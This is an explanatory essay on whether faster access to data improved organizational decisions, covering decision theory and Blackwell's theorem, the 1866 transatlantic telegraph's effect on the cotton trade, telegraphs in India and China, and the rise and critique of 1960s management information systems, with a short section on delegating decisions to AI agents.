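# Did faster access to data improve organizational decisions, and what follows for AI agents?

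## When faster information should help a decision, and how to test whether it does

Since the middle of the nineteenth century, organizations have adopted the electric telegraph, computerized reporting systems, spreadsheets, forecasting software and, most recently, AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and taking actions themselves. Buyers of each have expected it to improve their decisions. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, defines the value of information as the improvement in a decision's expected result that the information makes possible. By that standard, getting data sooner or in greater volume is valuable only if it leads somebody to make a different and better choice.

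Claims about these technologies often confuse speed of access, amount of data, decision quality, and confidence. Speed of access is how soon after an event the decision-maker can learn of it. The amount of data is how much the decision-maker receives. Decision quality is how good a choice was given what the decision-maker could have known. Because a good choice can turn out badly, quality can be judged only from the results of many choices. Confidence is how sure the decision-maker feels. A new system can increase one of these without changing the others. For example, a shopkeeper whose sales screen refreshes every minute but who orders stock only on Mondays has gained only speed.

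### A product launch, with and without a test

A company must decide whether to launch a product. The launch has a 0.5 probability of success, gaining 100 if it succeeds and losing 80 if it fails. Launching is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10 on average, and not launching is worth 0, so without more information the company should launch.

Suppose a market test is right 80% of the time, both for products that would succeed and for products that would fail. A favorable result raises the chance of success to 0.8, which makes launching worth 64. An unfavorable result lowers it to 0.2, so launching would lose 44 on average and the company drops the product. Favorable results come half the time, so the expected value with the test is 0.5 × 64 = 32. Launching without the test has an expected value of 10, so the test is worth 32 − 10 = 22, and the company should give up no more than that in fees and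 delay. If waiting for the result costs 25, the company should launch without it. An equally accurate test that takes a day instead of three months may be worth buying, in which case speed alone improves the decision.

If the test is instead right 52% of the time, an unfavorable result lowers the chance of success only to 0.48, and launching is still worth 48 − 41.6 = 6.4. The company should therefore launch whatever the result, and the expected result stays at 10. A manager who cancels after every unfavorable result can expect only 0.5 × (52 − 38.4) = 6.8, which is worse than launching without the test. With these payoffs, the test raises the expected result only when its accuracy exceeds five ninths, about 56%.

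### Blackwell's result

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved that a rational decider who can freely ignore information cannot, on average, end up worse off for having it, which is why the loss from 10 to 6.8 is avoidable. As Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, the decider can always disregard the signal and do what looked best beforehand.

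Blackwell's theorem goes further and compares two sources of information. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates it, if one source is a noisy version of the other, everyone who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, does at least as well with the cleaner source, whatever their goals and starting beliefs. The two market tests are related in this way, because replacing the 80% test's result with a coin flip fourteen times in fifteen produces a 52% test. The theorem concerns averages, so one product in five still flops after a favorable result from the better test. It also doesn't rank many pairs of sources, such as one that is better at spotting successes and another that is better at spotting flops.

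The theorem assumes that taking in the information requires no money, time or effort, that the decider reads it correctly, and that observing the world doesn't change it. It also assumes that the decider is free to choose again after each piece of news. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) prove in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* that better data can lead to worse results when a fixed rule or an outside party acts on the data. A company policy of canceling every product that fails its test fixes the result at 6.8, even if every manager involved understands the odds.

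### How organizations break the conditions

Information takes attention to process. Conversable Economist (2015), an economics blog, quotes at length a 1971 essay by Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, who wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." Simon suggested that friends work out what their daily newspaper cost them, including their reading time, because the recipient bears most of the cost of information. A reporting system therefore relieves an organization only if it absorbs more information than it produces, and it should aim to reduce the time managers spend receiving reports. The management scientist Russell Ackoff had made a related complaint about company computer systems in 1967.

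Information overload occurs when added information makes decisions worse because it exceeds the attention available. Rötzel (2024), in *The role of supplier-induced demand on the occurrence of information overload*, describes an inverted U in which performance rises with the amount of information up to a point, then falls. The curve is a rough guide because its shape depends on the task and the person, according to *Informational stress in cognitive systems*, and a company cannot look up its own peak. Rötzel's explanation of why organizations go past that point is more useful. Managers request more information than they need in order to feel less uncertain. The subordinates who write the reports know better than the manager how much the decision requires, and they can gain standing by writing longer reports than necessary. Rötzel's game-theoretic model of this behavior shows that self-interest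 can produce overload, but not how often it does.

Scarce attention can also make decisions worse without any overload. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a rational decider who receives free AI advice and then decides how much effort to spend investigating. The advice can make her sure enough to stop investigating, and her final choices can then be worse on average than they would have been without it. This can happen when there are three possible states of the world, but not when there are only two, such as a product succeeding or flopping. In the paper's three-state example, a patient may be severely ill, at low risk, or, most likely, someone the treatment would harm. The decider has made no mistake, because she counts the effort she saved, but an employer who sees only the outcomes may disagree.

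A second breach is mistaking noise for signal. Signal is the part of the data that is informative about the world, and noise is random variation. The manager who follows the 52% test reacts to noise. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, shows that deciders who overreact to evidence can do worse than if they had seen none, and their losses have no upper limit if the stakes are high enough. Those who underreact miss gains but never do worse than they would with no evidence. In the launch example, a manager who launched even after an unfavorable result from the 80% test would earn 10, the same as with no test. Frequent data give people more chances to overreact, as when a buyer changes stock orders with every daily fluctuation in sales. People can also count real evidence twice. Amin and colleagues model deciders who treat an AI recommendation as new evidence although it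 rests partly on facts they have already weighed, and find that a weak AI system can then lower the quality of their decisions.

People also change their behavior when they are measured. Suppose the product team's bonuses depend on the market test, and the team turns half of all unfavorable results into favorable ones. The expected result with the 80% test falls from 32 to 21. If the effort spent on pleasing testers also cuts the product's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.4, it falls to 7.2, less than the 10 the company would have earned without a test. This is true even if the managers know exactly what the team is doing and respond as well as they can.

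Metric fixation means pursuing a number instead of the goal it stands for, and it includes gaming the number. In an essay for Knowledge at Wharton, the historian Jerry Muller uses the term for the belief behind this behavior, that numerical indicators can and should replace experienced judgment and that rewards tied to them are the best motivation. But in *The Tyranny of Metrics*, he argues that numbers do good when they complement judgment.

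Confidence in a decision or tool is misplaced when it is stronger than the results justify. A manager who mistakes the 52% test for the 80% one expects to earn 32 from each product but earns 6.8. Some experiments suggest that extra information widens the gap between confidence and results. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which people's confidence rose more than their accuracy as they learned more. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov asked volunteers to predict professional basketball games from win records and halftime scores, and also gave half of them the team names. Those who knew the names were more confident but less accurate.

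*Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities* (Peterson and Pitz, 1986) reports an older experiment with a contrasting result. People gave a low and a high estimate of a quantity, and more information brought better predictions, wider ranges and less overconfidence. Perhaps people think about how wrong they could be when they name a range but not when they pick a winner. These were individuals making predictions for researchers, so applying the results to a management team is an inference.

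### Why the question is hard to test

Companies that buy a new system are often larger, richer or better run than those that do not, and might have pulled ahead anyway.

Results are also noisy. If one group of companies used the 80% test and another launched without testing, the average gap would be 22 per product, but a single launch can gain 100 or lose 80. Each group would need about a hundred products before the gap typically reached two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Detecting the harm from following the 52% test, a gap of 3.2, would take about 4,800 products per group. Few boards decide on even a hundred launches.

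User surveys do not settle the question either. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools. The median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR doubts even these estimates, because developers in its early-2025 trial had overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew of that finding, reported the smallest gains in value. Self-reports about decisions are probably less reliable than these reports about productivity, because a programmer can at least time a task, while a manager rarely learns how the rejected option would have turned out.

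Researchers have four main ways around these problems. One is a historical comparison of results before and after a technology arrived. For technologies long since replaced, this is often the only evidence. It is most convincing when the technology arrived suddenly, on a date its users did not choose. Its weakness is that wars and changes in prices or laws during the same years can also affect the results.

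In a laboratory experiment, researchers control what each person knows, so they can find out how information changes a choice and why. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose past cases from chest X-rays, adding AI predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Seeing the clinical history raised average diagnostic quality, but seeing the predictions did not, even though they were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Because some radiologists read the same cases with and without AI, the researchers could estimate why the predictions did not help. Their estimates suggest that radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading of the same image. A Bayesian with correct beliefs would have done no worse with the predictions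 than without them. Such a study leaves out the organization, including its budgets, bosses and routines, and the patient's later health.

A survey of hundreds or thousands of companies can show whether those that use more data perform better. On its own, it cannot separate the effect of the data from the qualities of the firms that chose to use it, and it relies on managers' own descriptions of how they work.

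A field experiment is a trial in a working organization in which chance determines who gets the new system. Chance evens out the differences between users and non-users, so this design gives the best evidence that the system caused a gap in results. It can still fail if participants avoid working without the system, as happened in a study by METR (2026). The study randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task that experienced open-source developers submitted. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a second round that began that August, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). METR considers the later figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. More developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50%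 of those surveyed said they held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. A field experiment also tests only one version of one tool, which its makers may have replaced before the results appear.

### Tools that inform and tools that decide

A decision support system gives a person data, models or forecasts, but the person still decides and can override its recommendations. An AI agent can also act. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorts agents' tools into those that read data, those that analyze it and action tools, which change something outside the agent, such as a file or an account balance. A chatbot can describe investment strategies, while an agent with a trading tool can place the trades. Among the publicly available tools that Stein tracked, action tools' estimated share of use rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein based the estimate on downloads,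 which show what people installed, not what their agents did.

Delegation is giving an agent the authority to decide, with or without a person reviewing the decision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also includes a transfer of responsibility and accountability in its definition. It recommends stricter controls on actions that can't be undone, such as a trade or a sent email, than on a draft. How much authority to give an agent is a separate question from how capable it is. In the framework of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), developers can give the same model, with the same tools, more or less freedom to proceed without its user.

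A system that informs a decision can also partly make it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies an older distinction from economics between formal authority, the official right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. If a system picks the three options a manager sees, it may hold much of the real authority even though the manager approves the final choice.

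Blackwell's result depends on the freedom to ignore information, and delegation also changes who holds that freedom. A manager can ignore a test that is only 52% accurate, but once the company delegates the launch decision, it relies on the agent to ignore it. An agent that weighs the evidence correctly earns 10 with the poor test and 32 with the good one, so it beats a manager who obeys every result. An agent that obeys every result earns 6.8 with the poor test, and it repeats the mistake on each launch decision until somebody checks.

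## The transatlantic telegraph and the cotton trade after 1866

In the 1860s, merchants in New York bought raw cotton from American growers, shipped it to Liverpool and sold it to the mills of Lancashire, then the center of the world's textile industry. With each purchase they had to guess what the cotton would sell for when it reached Liverpool. Their latest news from Liverpool came by steamship and was usually about ten days old. On July 28, 1866, a telegraph cable under the Atlantic began carrying messages, and the delay fell to about a day.

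Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, uses the cable to estimate the value of fresher news. The cable suits a before-and-after comparison because its start date was a surprise. Merchants could not have prepared for it, and nobody could have timed it to suit the cotton market. The first attempt, in 1857, ended when the cable snapped. The second worked for three weeks in 1858, but too slowly for business, and some newspapers suspected a hoax. Another cable broke in 1865. By the fifth attempt few people expected success, and the speed of the cable-laying ship depended on the weather.

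### What the merchants knew, day by day

Cotton made up more than half of American exports, and newspapers covered it in more detail than any other good. Steinwender collected daily figures from the *New York Times* and the *Liverpool Mercury* for 604 working days, covering the year before and the year after the cable opened. The figures include the price of the same grade of cotton, "middling American," in both ports, the number of bales shipped from New York to Liverpool, and the cost of freight. The newspapers also reported the date of the latest Liverpool prices and when they had reached New York, so Steinwender could tell which prices New York merchants did and did not know on any given day.

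In 1865, news of cotton prices still crossed the Atlantic by steamship. On September 30, traders in Liverpool learned that Lancashire held less cotton than people had thought, just as demand from the mills was rising. The Liverpool price rose from 21.5 to 24 pence a pound within two days. The New York price did not react because the news had not yet arrived. A ship that docked there on October 2 carried prices from September 23. When word of the jump arrived on October 9, the New York price rose at once. The *New York Times* reported an "unusually large quantity" of exports.

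In Steinwender's model, a merchant buys cotton in New York as long as the price he expects in Liverpool exceeds the New York price plus shipping. Competition among merchants bids up the New York price until that difference disappears. If every forecast were right, the Liverpool price on arrival would always equal the purchase price plus shipping. Any deviation is a forecasting error, so the price gap, after subtracting shipping, can be used to track how wrong the merchants were over time.

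The model moves in steps of roughly ten days, about the time a cargo needs to cross. In each step, Liverpool demand keeps a fraction ρ of its last departure from normal, plus a random shock with variance σ². A merchant with the cable knows today's demand, so his only error comes from the shock during the voyage and has variance σ². A merchant without it has also missed the most recent shock, a fraction ρ of which will remain when his cotton lands, so his error has variance σ²(1 + ρ²). With ρ at 0.7, the cable cuts that variance by about a third. For a given overall variability of demand, fresh news helps most at about this value of ρ, because if shocks die out quickly, even today's price is a poor guide to the price on arrival, and if they last, a ten-day-old price is nearly as good as a new one.

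Better forecasts should also make shipments vary more. Merchants who know a lot about current demand ship more when it is strong and less when it is weak, instead of sending the same amount every time, as they would if they knew nothing about it. Average shipments should rise too, because fresher news leads merchants to send more when demand is very high but doesn't reduce shipments when demand is so low that they would send nothing even without the cable.

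### Prices, shipments and the gain of 8%

Prices and shipments both moved in the predicted directions.

| | Year before the cable | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of latest news, in working days | 10.0 | 1.3 | −87% |
| Liverpool price minus New York price, pence per pound | 2.56 | 1.65 | −35% |
| Variance of that gap | 3.36 | 0.25 | −93% |
| Bales shipped per day | 460 | 632 | +37% |
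| Variance of daily shipments, in thousands of bales | 0.29 | 0.62 | +114% |
| Estimated yearly loss from price gaps, in pounds sterling | 838,000 | 109,000 | −87% |

The last row converts price gaps into monetary losses. When cotton is scarce in Liverpool and plentiful in New York, mills go without bales that they would have paid for, and no one gains the lost value. Steinwender shows that the loss on a shipment is at least the square of the price gap (net of transport costs) divided by 2(b_D + b_S), where b_D and b_S are the slopes of the demand and supply curves. Because the formula squares the gap, volatility increases the loss. A gap that alternates between 0 and 4 pence causes twice the loss of a steady gap of 2 pence.

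The yearly saving comes to about 8% of the value of American cotton exports, with a 95% interval of 4% to 13%. Three-quarters of it came from the steadier price gap, that is, from better-timed shipments to Liverpool. As Steinwender wrote in an article for LSE Business Review, "when millers wanted more cotton, the cotton was there." The rest came from a larger volume of trade. Without the autumn 1865 episode, the saving is still 7%. The estimates of the saving are less certain than the price figures because they depend on estimated slopes for supply and demand.

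The American Civil War is the obvious rival explanation, since it ended only three months before the data begin. Steinwender controls for transport costs and for how much cotton reached New York, and excludes four weeks in May 1866 when fear of war between Austria and Prussia stopped exports. The average gap still falls by 0.91 pence, though those four weeks account for about a third of the fall in its variance.

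Steamships provide another check, because weather made some faster than others. Across both years, each additional day of delay was associated with about 23% higher variance. When Steinwender compares only within each year, the estimate drops to 15% and falls just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold.

The most direct evidence is that New York cotton prices followed the latest Liverpool price known in New York, both before and after the cable. Before the cable, a 1% rise in the last Liverpool price to arrive by ship was associated with a 0.43% rise in the New York price, while the previous day's Liverpool price, which no one in New York had seen, made no difference. After the cable, New York prices followed the telegraphed price and not the one a ship would have brought. Shipments also followed the news in the year before the cable, but the estimates for the year after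 it are too imprecise to show whether they still did.

The model predicts smaller stocks in Liverpool. Stocks did roughly halve over the longer run, but they grew in the first year. The model's basic version also predicts that shipments would rise by only about 4%. Adding a margin that merchants demanded for risk before the cable raises the prediction to about 36%, close to the actual rise. Steinwender chose that margin to see whether risk could explain the shortfall, so the fit is suggestive at most. Contemporaries did talk about risk, and Matthew Hammond, a historian of the cotton trade, overstated the cable's effect when he claimed in 1897 that it had replaced the importing merchant's "blind speculation" with "a probability bordering on certainty." Merchants' forecasts had improved, and they had good reason to trust them more, but demand could still change while the cotton was at sea.

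### Why fresher news helped here

Fresher news was likely to improve decisions in the cotton trade because the Liverpool price was what buyers were actually paying, on the exchange where the merchant would sell, for a grade that both ports defined in the same way. Yates (1986), in *The Telegraph's Effect on Nineteenth Century Markets and Firms*, argues that the telegraph favored open markets for goods like cotton that a few standard words could describe. Makers of steam boilers and sewing machines, whose customers needed long explanations and later repairs, tended to build their own sales organizations instead.

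The news also took little money or attention to follow, because both exchanges had newsrooms where merchants could read the latest prices for free and the essential message was one number.

Merchants could make the decision again every working day, so one bad guess mattered little and repeated bad guesses soon became obvious. A merchant who overestimated Liverpool demand found out within weeks, when he sold at a loss. He could not hide the mistake in a report, and he had many competitors. Steinwender did not compare cotton with a trade that lacked these features, so their importance is an inference, but they match the conditions under which information should, in theory, help.

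The merchants also seem to have weighed the news sensibly. After the cable, the gap between New York's price and the last known Liverpool price shrank and became steadier. It should have stayed the same if merchants had taken the Liverpool price at face value. Steinwender concludes that they had given old prices less weight, knowing that the market had probably moved, and gave the latest price more weight once the news was fresh.

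Warehouses could not substitute for the cable. Mills held only about a fifth of the stock, because cotton was bulky, tied up capital and burned easily. Owners of cotton stored near the port had no reason to release enough to offset a price rise, since they expected to need some of it later. In Steinwender's simulations, the cable's benefit was about the same as that of cutting storage costs by 20%.

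These findings describe the market as a whole. Steinwender has no record of any merchant's forecasts and assumes that merchants were rational, so the study cannot show whether individual traders became better judges or whether competition simply corrected their errors faster. In the model, every merchant gets the news at once, and competition holds expected profits at zero both before and after the cable. The 8% gain therefore goes to growers and mills. This is awkward for anyone buying an information system, because a cotton merchant who checked his own books for the gain might have found nothing.

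### Telegraphs and grain prices in British India

Cotton merchants could act on the news because they already had steamships, but India in the 1860s had few railways, and its unpaved roads were nearly useless in the rains. *Information and Price Convergence* (Andrabi, Bharat and Kuehlwein, 2021) uses yearly rice and wheat prices in up to 192 districts from 1862 to 1920 to compare the price gap between two districts before and after the government linked them by telegraph.

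Where there was no railway, a telegraph link narrowed price gaps by 7% to 13%, with the larger effect for rice. In simpler estimates, the effect is under 1% for wheat and about 4% for rice. The effect is larger after accounting separately for districts within 100 miles of a telegraph, which apparently got the news secondhand and benefited too.

The government did not place its telegraph lines at random, and towns with growing trade might have received them first, but military and administrative needs mattered more. Controlling for district income did not weaken the effect, although income figures cover only a small part of the sample. Andrabi, Bharat and Kuehlwein (2023), the published version of the study, adds that the timing of the benefits to neighboring districts points to the telegraph as the cause.

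The effect was stronger along the Ganges and the Grand Trunk Road, an old trade route, where moving grain was easier. Transport was a complement to the telegraph, something it needed to be useful. Railways narrowed price gaps more than telegraphs did, and the two together explain only about 15% of the convergence in wheat prices over the period and 28% in rice prices. Yearly prices also cannot show whether grain arrived in the right week, and better timing of shipments was the main source of the gain in cotton.

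Research on China is consistent with this. According to *Communication Infrastructure and Stabilizing Food Prices*, nineteenth-century telegraph lines made extreme grain prices less frequent and less severe while railroads were still scarce. They also made local prices more sensitive to bad weather in other connected regions. The Economic History Society's *Wiring China* reports larger effects in places that already had groups of long-distance traders.

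### The telegraph in railroad management

Historians disagree about how readily railroads used the telegraph to manage their own operations. The business historian Alfred Chandler wrote that "the railroad and the telegraph marched across the continent in unison." Schwantes disputes this in *Iron Horses Versus Lightning Wires*, finding that managers resisted the telegraph for decades after the Civil War, even on progressive lines such as the Erie and the Pennsylvania. Schwantes writes in *Disinterest and Distrust* that most managers before the war thought the telegraph expensive and unreliable. They ran trains by strict timetables, which they considered safe and efficient enough.

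How managers used information depended heavily on pressure to cut costs. *Investing in Information* (Yates, 1991) describes how the New York and Erie and the Pennsylvania railroads, squeezed by competition in the 1850s, built reporting systems that let senior managers compare their divisions. The Illinois Central, at one point the longest railroad in the country, faced less competition and had income from land sales. Its managers trusted personal leadership and collected little more information than they needed for safety, honesty and cash flow until a new president began to change this in 1887.

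These histories show who used the telegraph and reports, and for what, but they do not measure whether managers made better decisions as a result. In *The Magnetic Telegraph, Price and Quantity Data, and the New Management*, Field (1992) identified savings in capital where firms used the telegraph to control their logistics tightly, but thought the contribution of telegraphed prices to economic growth was unclear. Steinwender's later estimate fills part of that gap for cotton.

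The telegraph also let headquarters take decisions back from people in the field. Sales agents had often cut prices without approval, because waiting for a letter could lose the order. Du Pont, the gunpowder maker, used the telegraph from 1856 to confirm orders and arrange deliveries, but it was still quarreling with agents over unauthorized price cuts near the end of the century. At Repauno Chemical, which Du Pont partly owned, the Chicago agent had to consult the home office before matching a competitor's price, and Du Pont's own representative in Chicago mocked him for it. Repauno's practice became the model for all of Du Pont in the early twentieth century.

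## Management information systems in companies of the 1960s and 1970s

By the late 1950s many of the largest American companies used computers for payroll and other clerical work. At a small conference in 1959, consultants, computer makers and corporate staff proposed using computers for much more. Charles Stein, a consultant, described an "integrated management information system" that would meet the needs of managers at every level in a "timely, accurate and useful manner." It would run the payroll, bill customers, give executives constantly updated forecasts and show immediately how any department's decision would affect the company's profits. Promoters soon called it the "total system."

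The total system was meant to give managers all of the company's information, but no one had first worked out which decisions that information would change. The telegraph, by contrast, had given a cotton merchant one price that he knew how to use.

### Who wanted a total system

In a 2001 article in the *Business History Review*, the historian Thomas Haigh traced the idea of the management information system to a group who called themselves "systems men." These staff specialists in large companies designed forms and wrote procedure manuals, and they wanted executives to treat them as experts in management. In a 1959 survey, about 80% of their departments handled manuals, forms and the simplification of clerical work, and few did anything more ambitious. Meanwhile, punch-card supervisors were taking charge of many of the new computers. Presenting the computer as a source of information for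 executives, and not just a way to speed up clerical work, gave the systems men a claim to run it. It also helped them challenge the accountants, who supplied top managers with financial reports and usually controlled the computer department.

Computer makers had an obvious interest in promoting total systems, which required more terminals and storage than a payroll system did. A 1965 Univac advertisement promised to monitor every area of a business "on an absolutely current basis" (quoted in Haigh 2002, *Lost In Translation*). Such promises were hard to disprove because nobody could measure a general improvement in management. Companies could check whether a computer had saved money on clerks, and often it had not. The head of management information systems at General Electric even argued that a system did not deserve to be called a management information system if cost savings could justify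 it.

Many managers liked the idea too. As Ward (1968) pointed out in *Management Concepts*, they made many decisions with inadequate information, so complete information sounded "a few stages removed from paradise." Coverage in the business press also made companies more likely to create a senior post for management information systems, according to *From EDP to MIS*, a study of 430 large corporations between 1964 and 1994.

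### What companies built

Haigh found no record of any major company completing a total system in the 1960s or 1970s. A 1966 survey of 33 manufacturers by the consulting firm Booz, Allen and Hamilton found that all were working on objectives for a total system, but none treated linking its programs as an immediate goal or planned to put a terminal in its boardroom. The computers were not powerful enough. Programs that shared files also depended on one another, so a small change to one could disable the rest. Designers had planned to ask each manager, from the president down, what information he needed, but managers gave poor answers, and their needs would have changed before anyone finished the system.

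Companies added printed reports to the systems that already handled their transactions, and some called the result the first phase of something larger. RCA, a computer maker, used that label for a spare-parts inventory system that periodically produced accounting reports. According to *A Critical Analysis of Decision Support Systems Research* (Arnott and Pervan, 2005), the typical report was several dozen pages thick and held little that managers could use. But Richard Canning, who published a newsletter on business computing, concluded in 1968 that the best systems, though limited, gave top managers valuable regular reports.

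### Ackoff's five assumptions

The best-known critic of management information systems was Russell Ackoff of the University of Pennsylvania, who worked in operations research, which applies mathematical models to running organizations. In *Management Misinformation Systems* (1967), he argued that the systems' designers relied on five mistaken assumptions.

Ackoff thought managers suffered more from an excess of irrelevant information than from the lack of relevant information that designers assumed was their main problem. He had seen managers receive a stock report of about 600 pages every day, and he himself received an average of 43 hours of unsolicited reading a week. He wanted systems to filter and condense what managers already received, an aim similar to that of Simon's 1971 essay.

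Designers also assumed that managers need the information they ask for. Ackoff replied that a manager cannot know what he needs without a sound model of the decision, and that a manager who lacks one plays safe and asks for everything. At a major oil company, marketing managers listed almost 70 variables that might predict sales at a new service station. Market researchers added about half as many again, compared all of them with sales at existing stations, and based their forecasts on the roughly 35 that were statistically significant. An operations research team then predicted sales better using only traffic flow. The team later explained sales by how much time drivers thought they would lose by stopping, which also accounted for most of the other variables. Ackoff does not say why the longer formula did worse, but it probably fitted noise in the sales of the existing stations.

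Ackoff also disputed the assumption that a manager with the right information would decide well. He argued that many problems have too many possible solutions for judgment to find a good one, and that intuition handles probabilities badly. His example was the chance that two people in a group of 25 share a birthday, which is about 57%, far higher than most people guess. He wanted companies to give managers rules for such decisions, or feedback on their results so they could learn from mistakes.

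Designers expected better communication between departments to improve performance. Ackoff described a department store where it made performance worse. The store judged its merchandising department, which set prices, by gross sales and its purchasing department by how quickly stock sold. Merchandising asked for enough stock to meet its most optimistic forecast, and purchasing, knowing this, bought only the amount it expected to sell. When merchandising learned of the smaller order, it adjusted the price to match, and purchasing cut the order again.

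Suppose the optimistic forecast is always 20% above the expected one, and purchasing first buys 100 units. Merchandising raises the price until its optimistic forecast is 100. Expected sales are then 83, so purchasing buys 83. After ten such rounds, purchasing buys 16. The store prevented this by forbidding the departments to communicate. Ackoff admitted that he had caricatured the case, but the cause was clearly metric fixation, and better information helped each department pursue its own metric.

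Finally, designers assumed that managers needed to know how to use a system but not how it worked. A company chairman asked Ackoff whether a division should replace its computer equipment, bought about a year earlier for roughly $2 million, with machines costing several times as much. The computer reordered parts when stock fell to a set level. Ackoff took a list of about 30 parts and began plotting their stock levels by hand from old daily reports. For more than half the parts, the program had confused the reorder level with the maximum stock level, so it ordered more when stock was already at its maximum. By his rough estimate, the system cost almost $150,000 a month more than the manual one it had replaced. The division's managers could have asked the same simple questions, but they felt incompetent to do so.

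### How good Ackoff's evidence was

Most of these cases come from Ackoff's consulting, and he names none of the companies, so readers cannot check them. Companies often call in a consultant because they suspect trouble, so the systems he saw may have been worse than average. He wrote that most of them had fallen short of expectations, but did not say how many he had seen.

He did report one experiment, in which a panel of experts picked four above-average and four below-average articles from the operations research literature. The articles' authors wrote a half-hour examination on each. Writers deleted words to make versions two-thirds and one-third as long as each article, and also wrote an abstract. Graduate students then read one version of each of four articles and took the examinations. Their scores did not differ significantly between the full and shortened versions. Students who read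 only the abstract did worse than the others on the above-average articles and better on the below-average ones.

Two students read each version of each article, which implies about 16 students in all and eight scores per average. With so few scores, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss from cutting the articles. Ackoff conceded that the sample was too small for general conclusions. The experiment also tested what students understood rather than what managers decided.

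Ackoff also did not show that his remedy worked. He wanted designers to start from the decisions a company should be making, including those it was making by default. One company he studied had gone up to twenty years without reconsidering whether to make or buy certain parts. The system he proposed would record the predicted result of each decision and compare it with the actual one. His example was a company that forecast sales in about 200 marketing areas every month and investigated any gap between forecast and actual sales that was too large to be chance. That system was only partly in operation, and Ackoff gave no figures on whether the company's decisions had improved.

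### Dearden and the case against real time

John Dearden, a Harvard expert on financial controls, doubted that a general science of information systems existed, and wrote that the "systems approach" was "merely an elaborate phrase for good management." As Haigh recounts, Dearden accepted that computers had helped companies tie together production, ordering and distribution. But he argued that finance and marketing needed entirely different information, and that a company with poor financial controls needed better managers.

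Dearden also opposed real-time systems, which update their records as events happen, in "The Myth of Real-Time Management Information" (*Harvard Business Review*, 1966). Promoters of these systems often cited SABRE, the reservation network that IBM built with American Airlines. Haigh points out that a reservation clerk must know immediately whether a seat is free, while senior managers have much less need for instant figures. Carter (1984), in *The Cost of Management Information*, reports that faster information improves some decisions, leaves others unaffected and hinders others.

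In 1972 Dearden returned to the subject in "MIS Is a Mirage," a title that, in Arnott and Pervan's view, captured the feelings of the time. Other critics had joined him by then, including Ridley Rhind, a McKinsey consultant, who wrote in 1969 that top managers have little interest in the data companies collect for daily operations, even in summary. Like Ackoff, both men argued from experience, and none of the critics compared companies with such systems to companies without them.

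In the 1970s developers turned to decision support systems, which were usually smaller and built for one manager and one type of decision. Finding out what information managers needed remained difficult. Twelve years after Ackoff's article, EDP Analyzer's *What Information Do Managers Need?* (1979) addressed the question again and discussed a method that began with a manager's "critical success factors," the few things that must go right.

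### Testing the overload claim

Ackoff's claim about overload is the easiest of the five to test. Most researchers have tested it in laboratories, but in 1980 Charles O'Reilly published a questionnaire study of people at work. According to Buchanan and Kock's *Information Overload and Worker Performance*, people who reported too little information performed better than those who reported too much, but were less satisfied. This fits Ackoff's view that what managers want is a poor guide to what they need.

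The study cannot show that the information caused the difference. A struggling employee may feel swamped by an amount of information that a colleague handles easily, and people in the hardest jobs may receive the most information. O'Reilly also relied on people's own reports of overload, which may be a poor measure of how much information they receive.

Buchanan and Kock's own survey gives some reason for that doubt. They questioned 108 MBA students in the United States and New Zealand, nearly all of whom held professional jobs, and 66.4% said they usually experienced information overload. The intensity of overload had little correlation with the number of pages people read per day (0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) or the number of times a day they received information from others (0.04). Its correlation with a preference for the big picture over details was higher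 but still weak (0.22). People who felt more overloaded were also more likely to think that overload harmed the quality of their work (0.41), but both measures relied on the respondents' own impressions.

Laboratory results conflict. In a 1992 experiment that Buchanan and Kock review, more information kept improving decisions when people had enough time, but under time pressure decisions improved at first and then got worse. In a 1989 experiment, more varied information slowed people down but left their profits unchanged. In a 1997 experiment with groups, the amount of information affected decisions but time pressure did not.

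Some of the disagreement may come from measurement. Speier, Valacich and Vessey note that researchers have measured information load in different ways, including the number of pieces of information, the number of alternatives and the diversity of the material. A larger supply of information also does not necessarily burden the reader, as Rudd and Rudd argue about libraries. By the same reasoning, Ackoff's 600-page report could overload only managers who tried to read it. The experiments support a narrower claim than Ackoff's, that extra information can harm the decisions of people who are short of time. Many managers are short of time, but these studies do not show how often company reports made their decisions worse.

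### Ackoff's points after cheap computing

In *Management Misinformation Systems*, an essay that borrows Ackoff's title, Lyytinen and Grover (2017) ask which of his points still hold now that companies can store and analyze data cheaply. They estimate that the $2 million system he examined would have cost at most $2,000 in 2017.

| Ackoff | Lyytinen and Grover |
|---|---|
| Managers receive too much irrelevant information. | Managers fail to discover what is relevant in data that seems irrelevant. |
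| Managers cannot know what they need without a model of the decision. | Managers should gather all they can in order to discover what they need. |
| Information alone does not ensure good decisions. | This still holds, but fast feedback and experiments help managers find better rules. |
| Communication can do harm when departments have conflicting measures. | Sharing data makes joint decisions more likely, even when measures conflict. |
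| Managers must be able to evaluate a system before the company installs it. | Managers cannot understand how systems work, but must be able to make them work in their business. |

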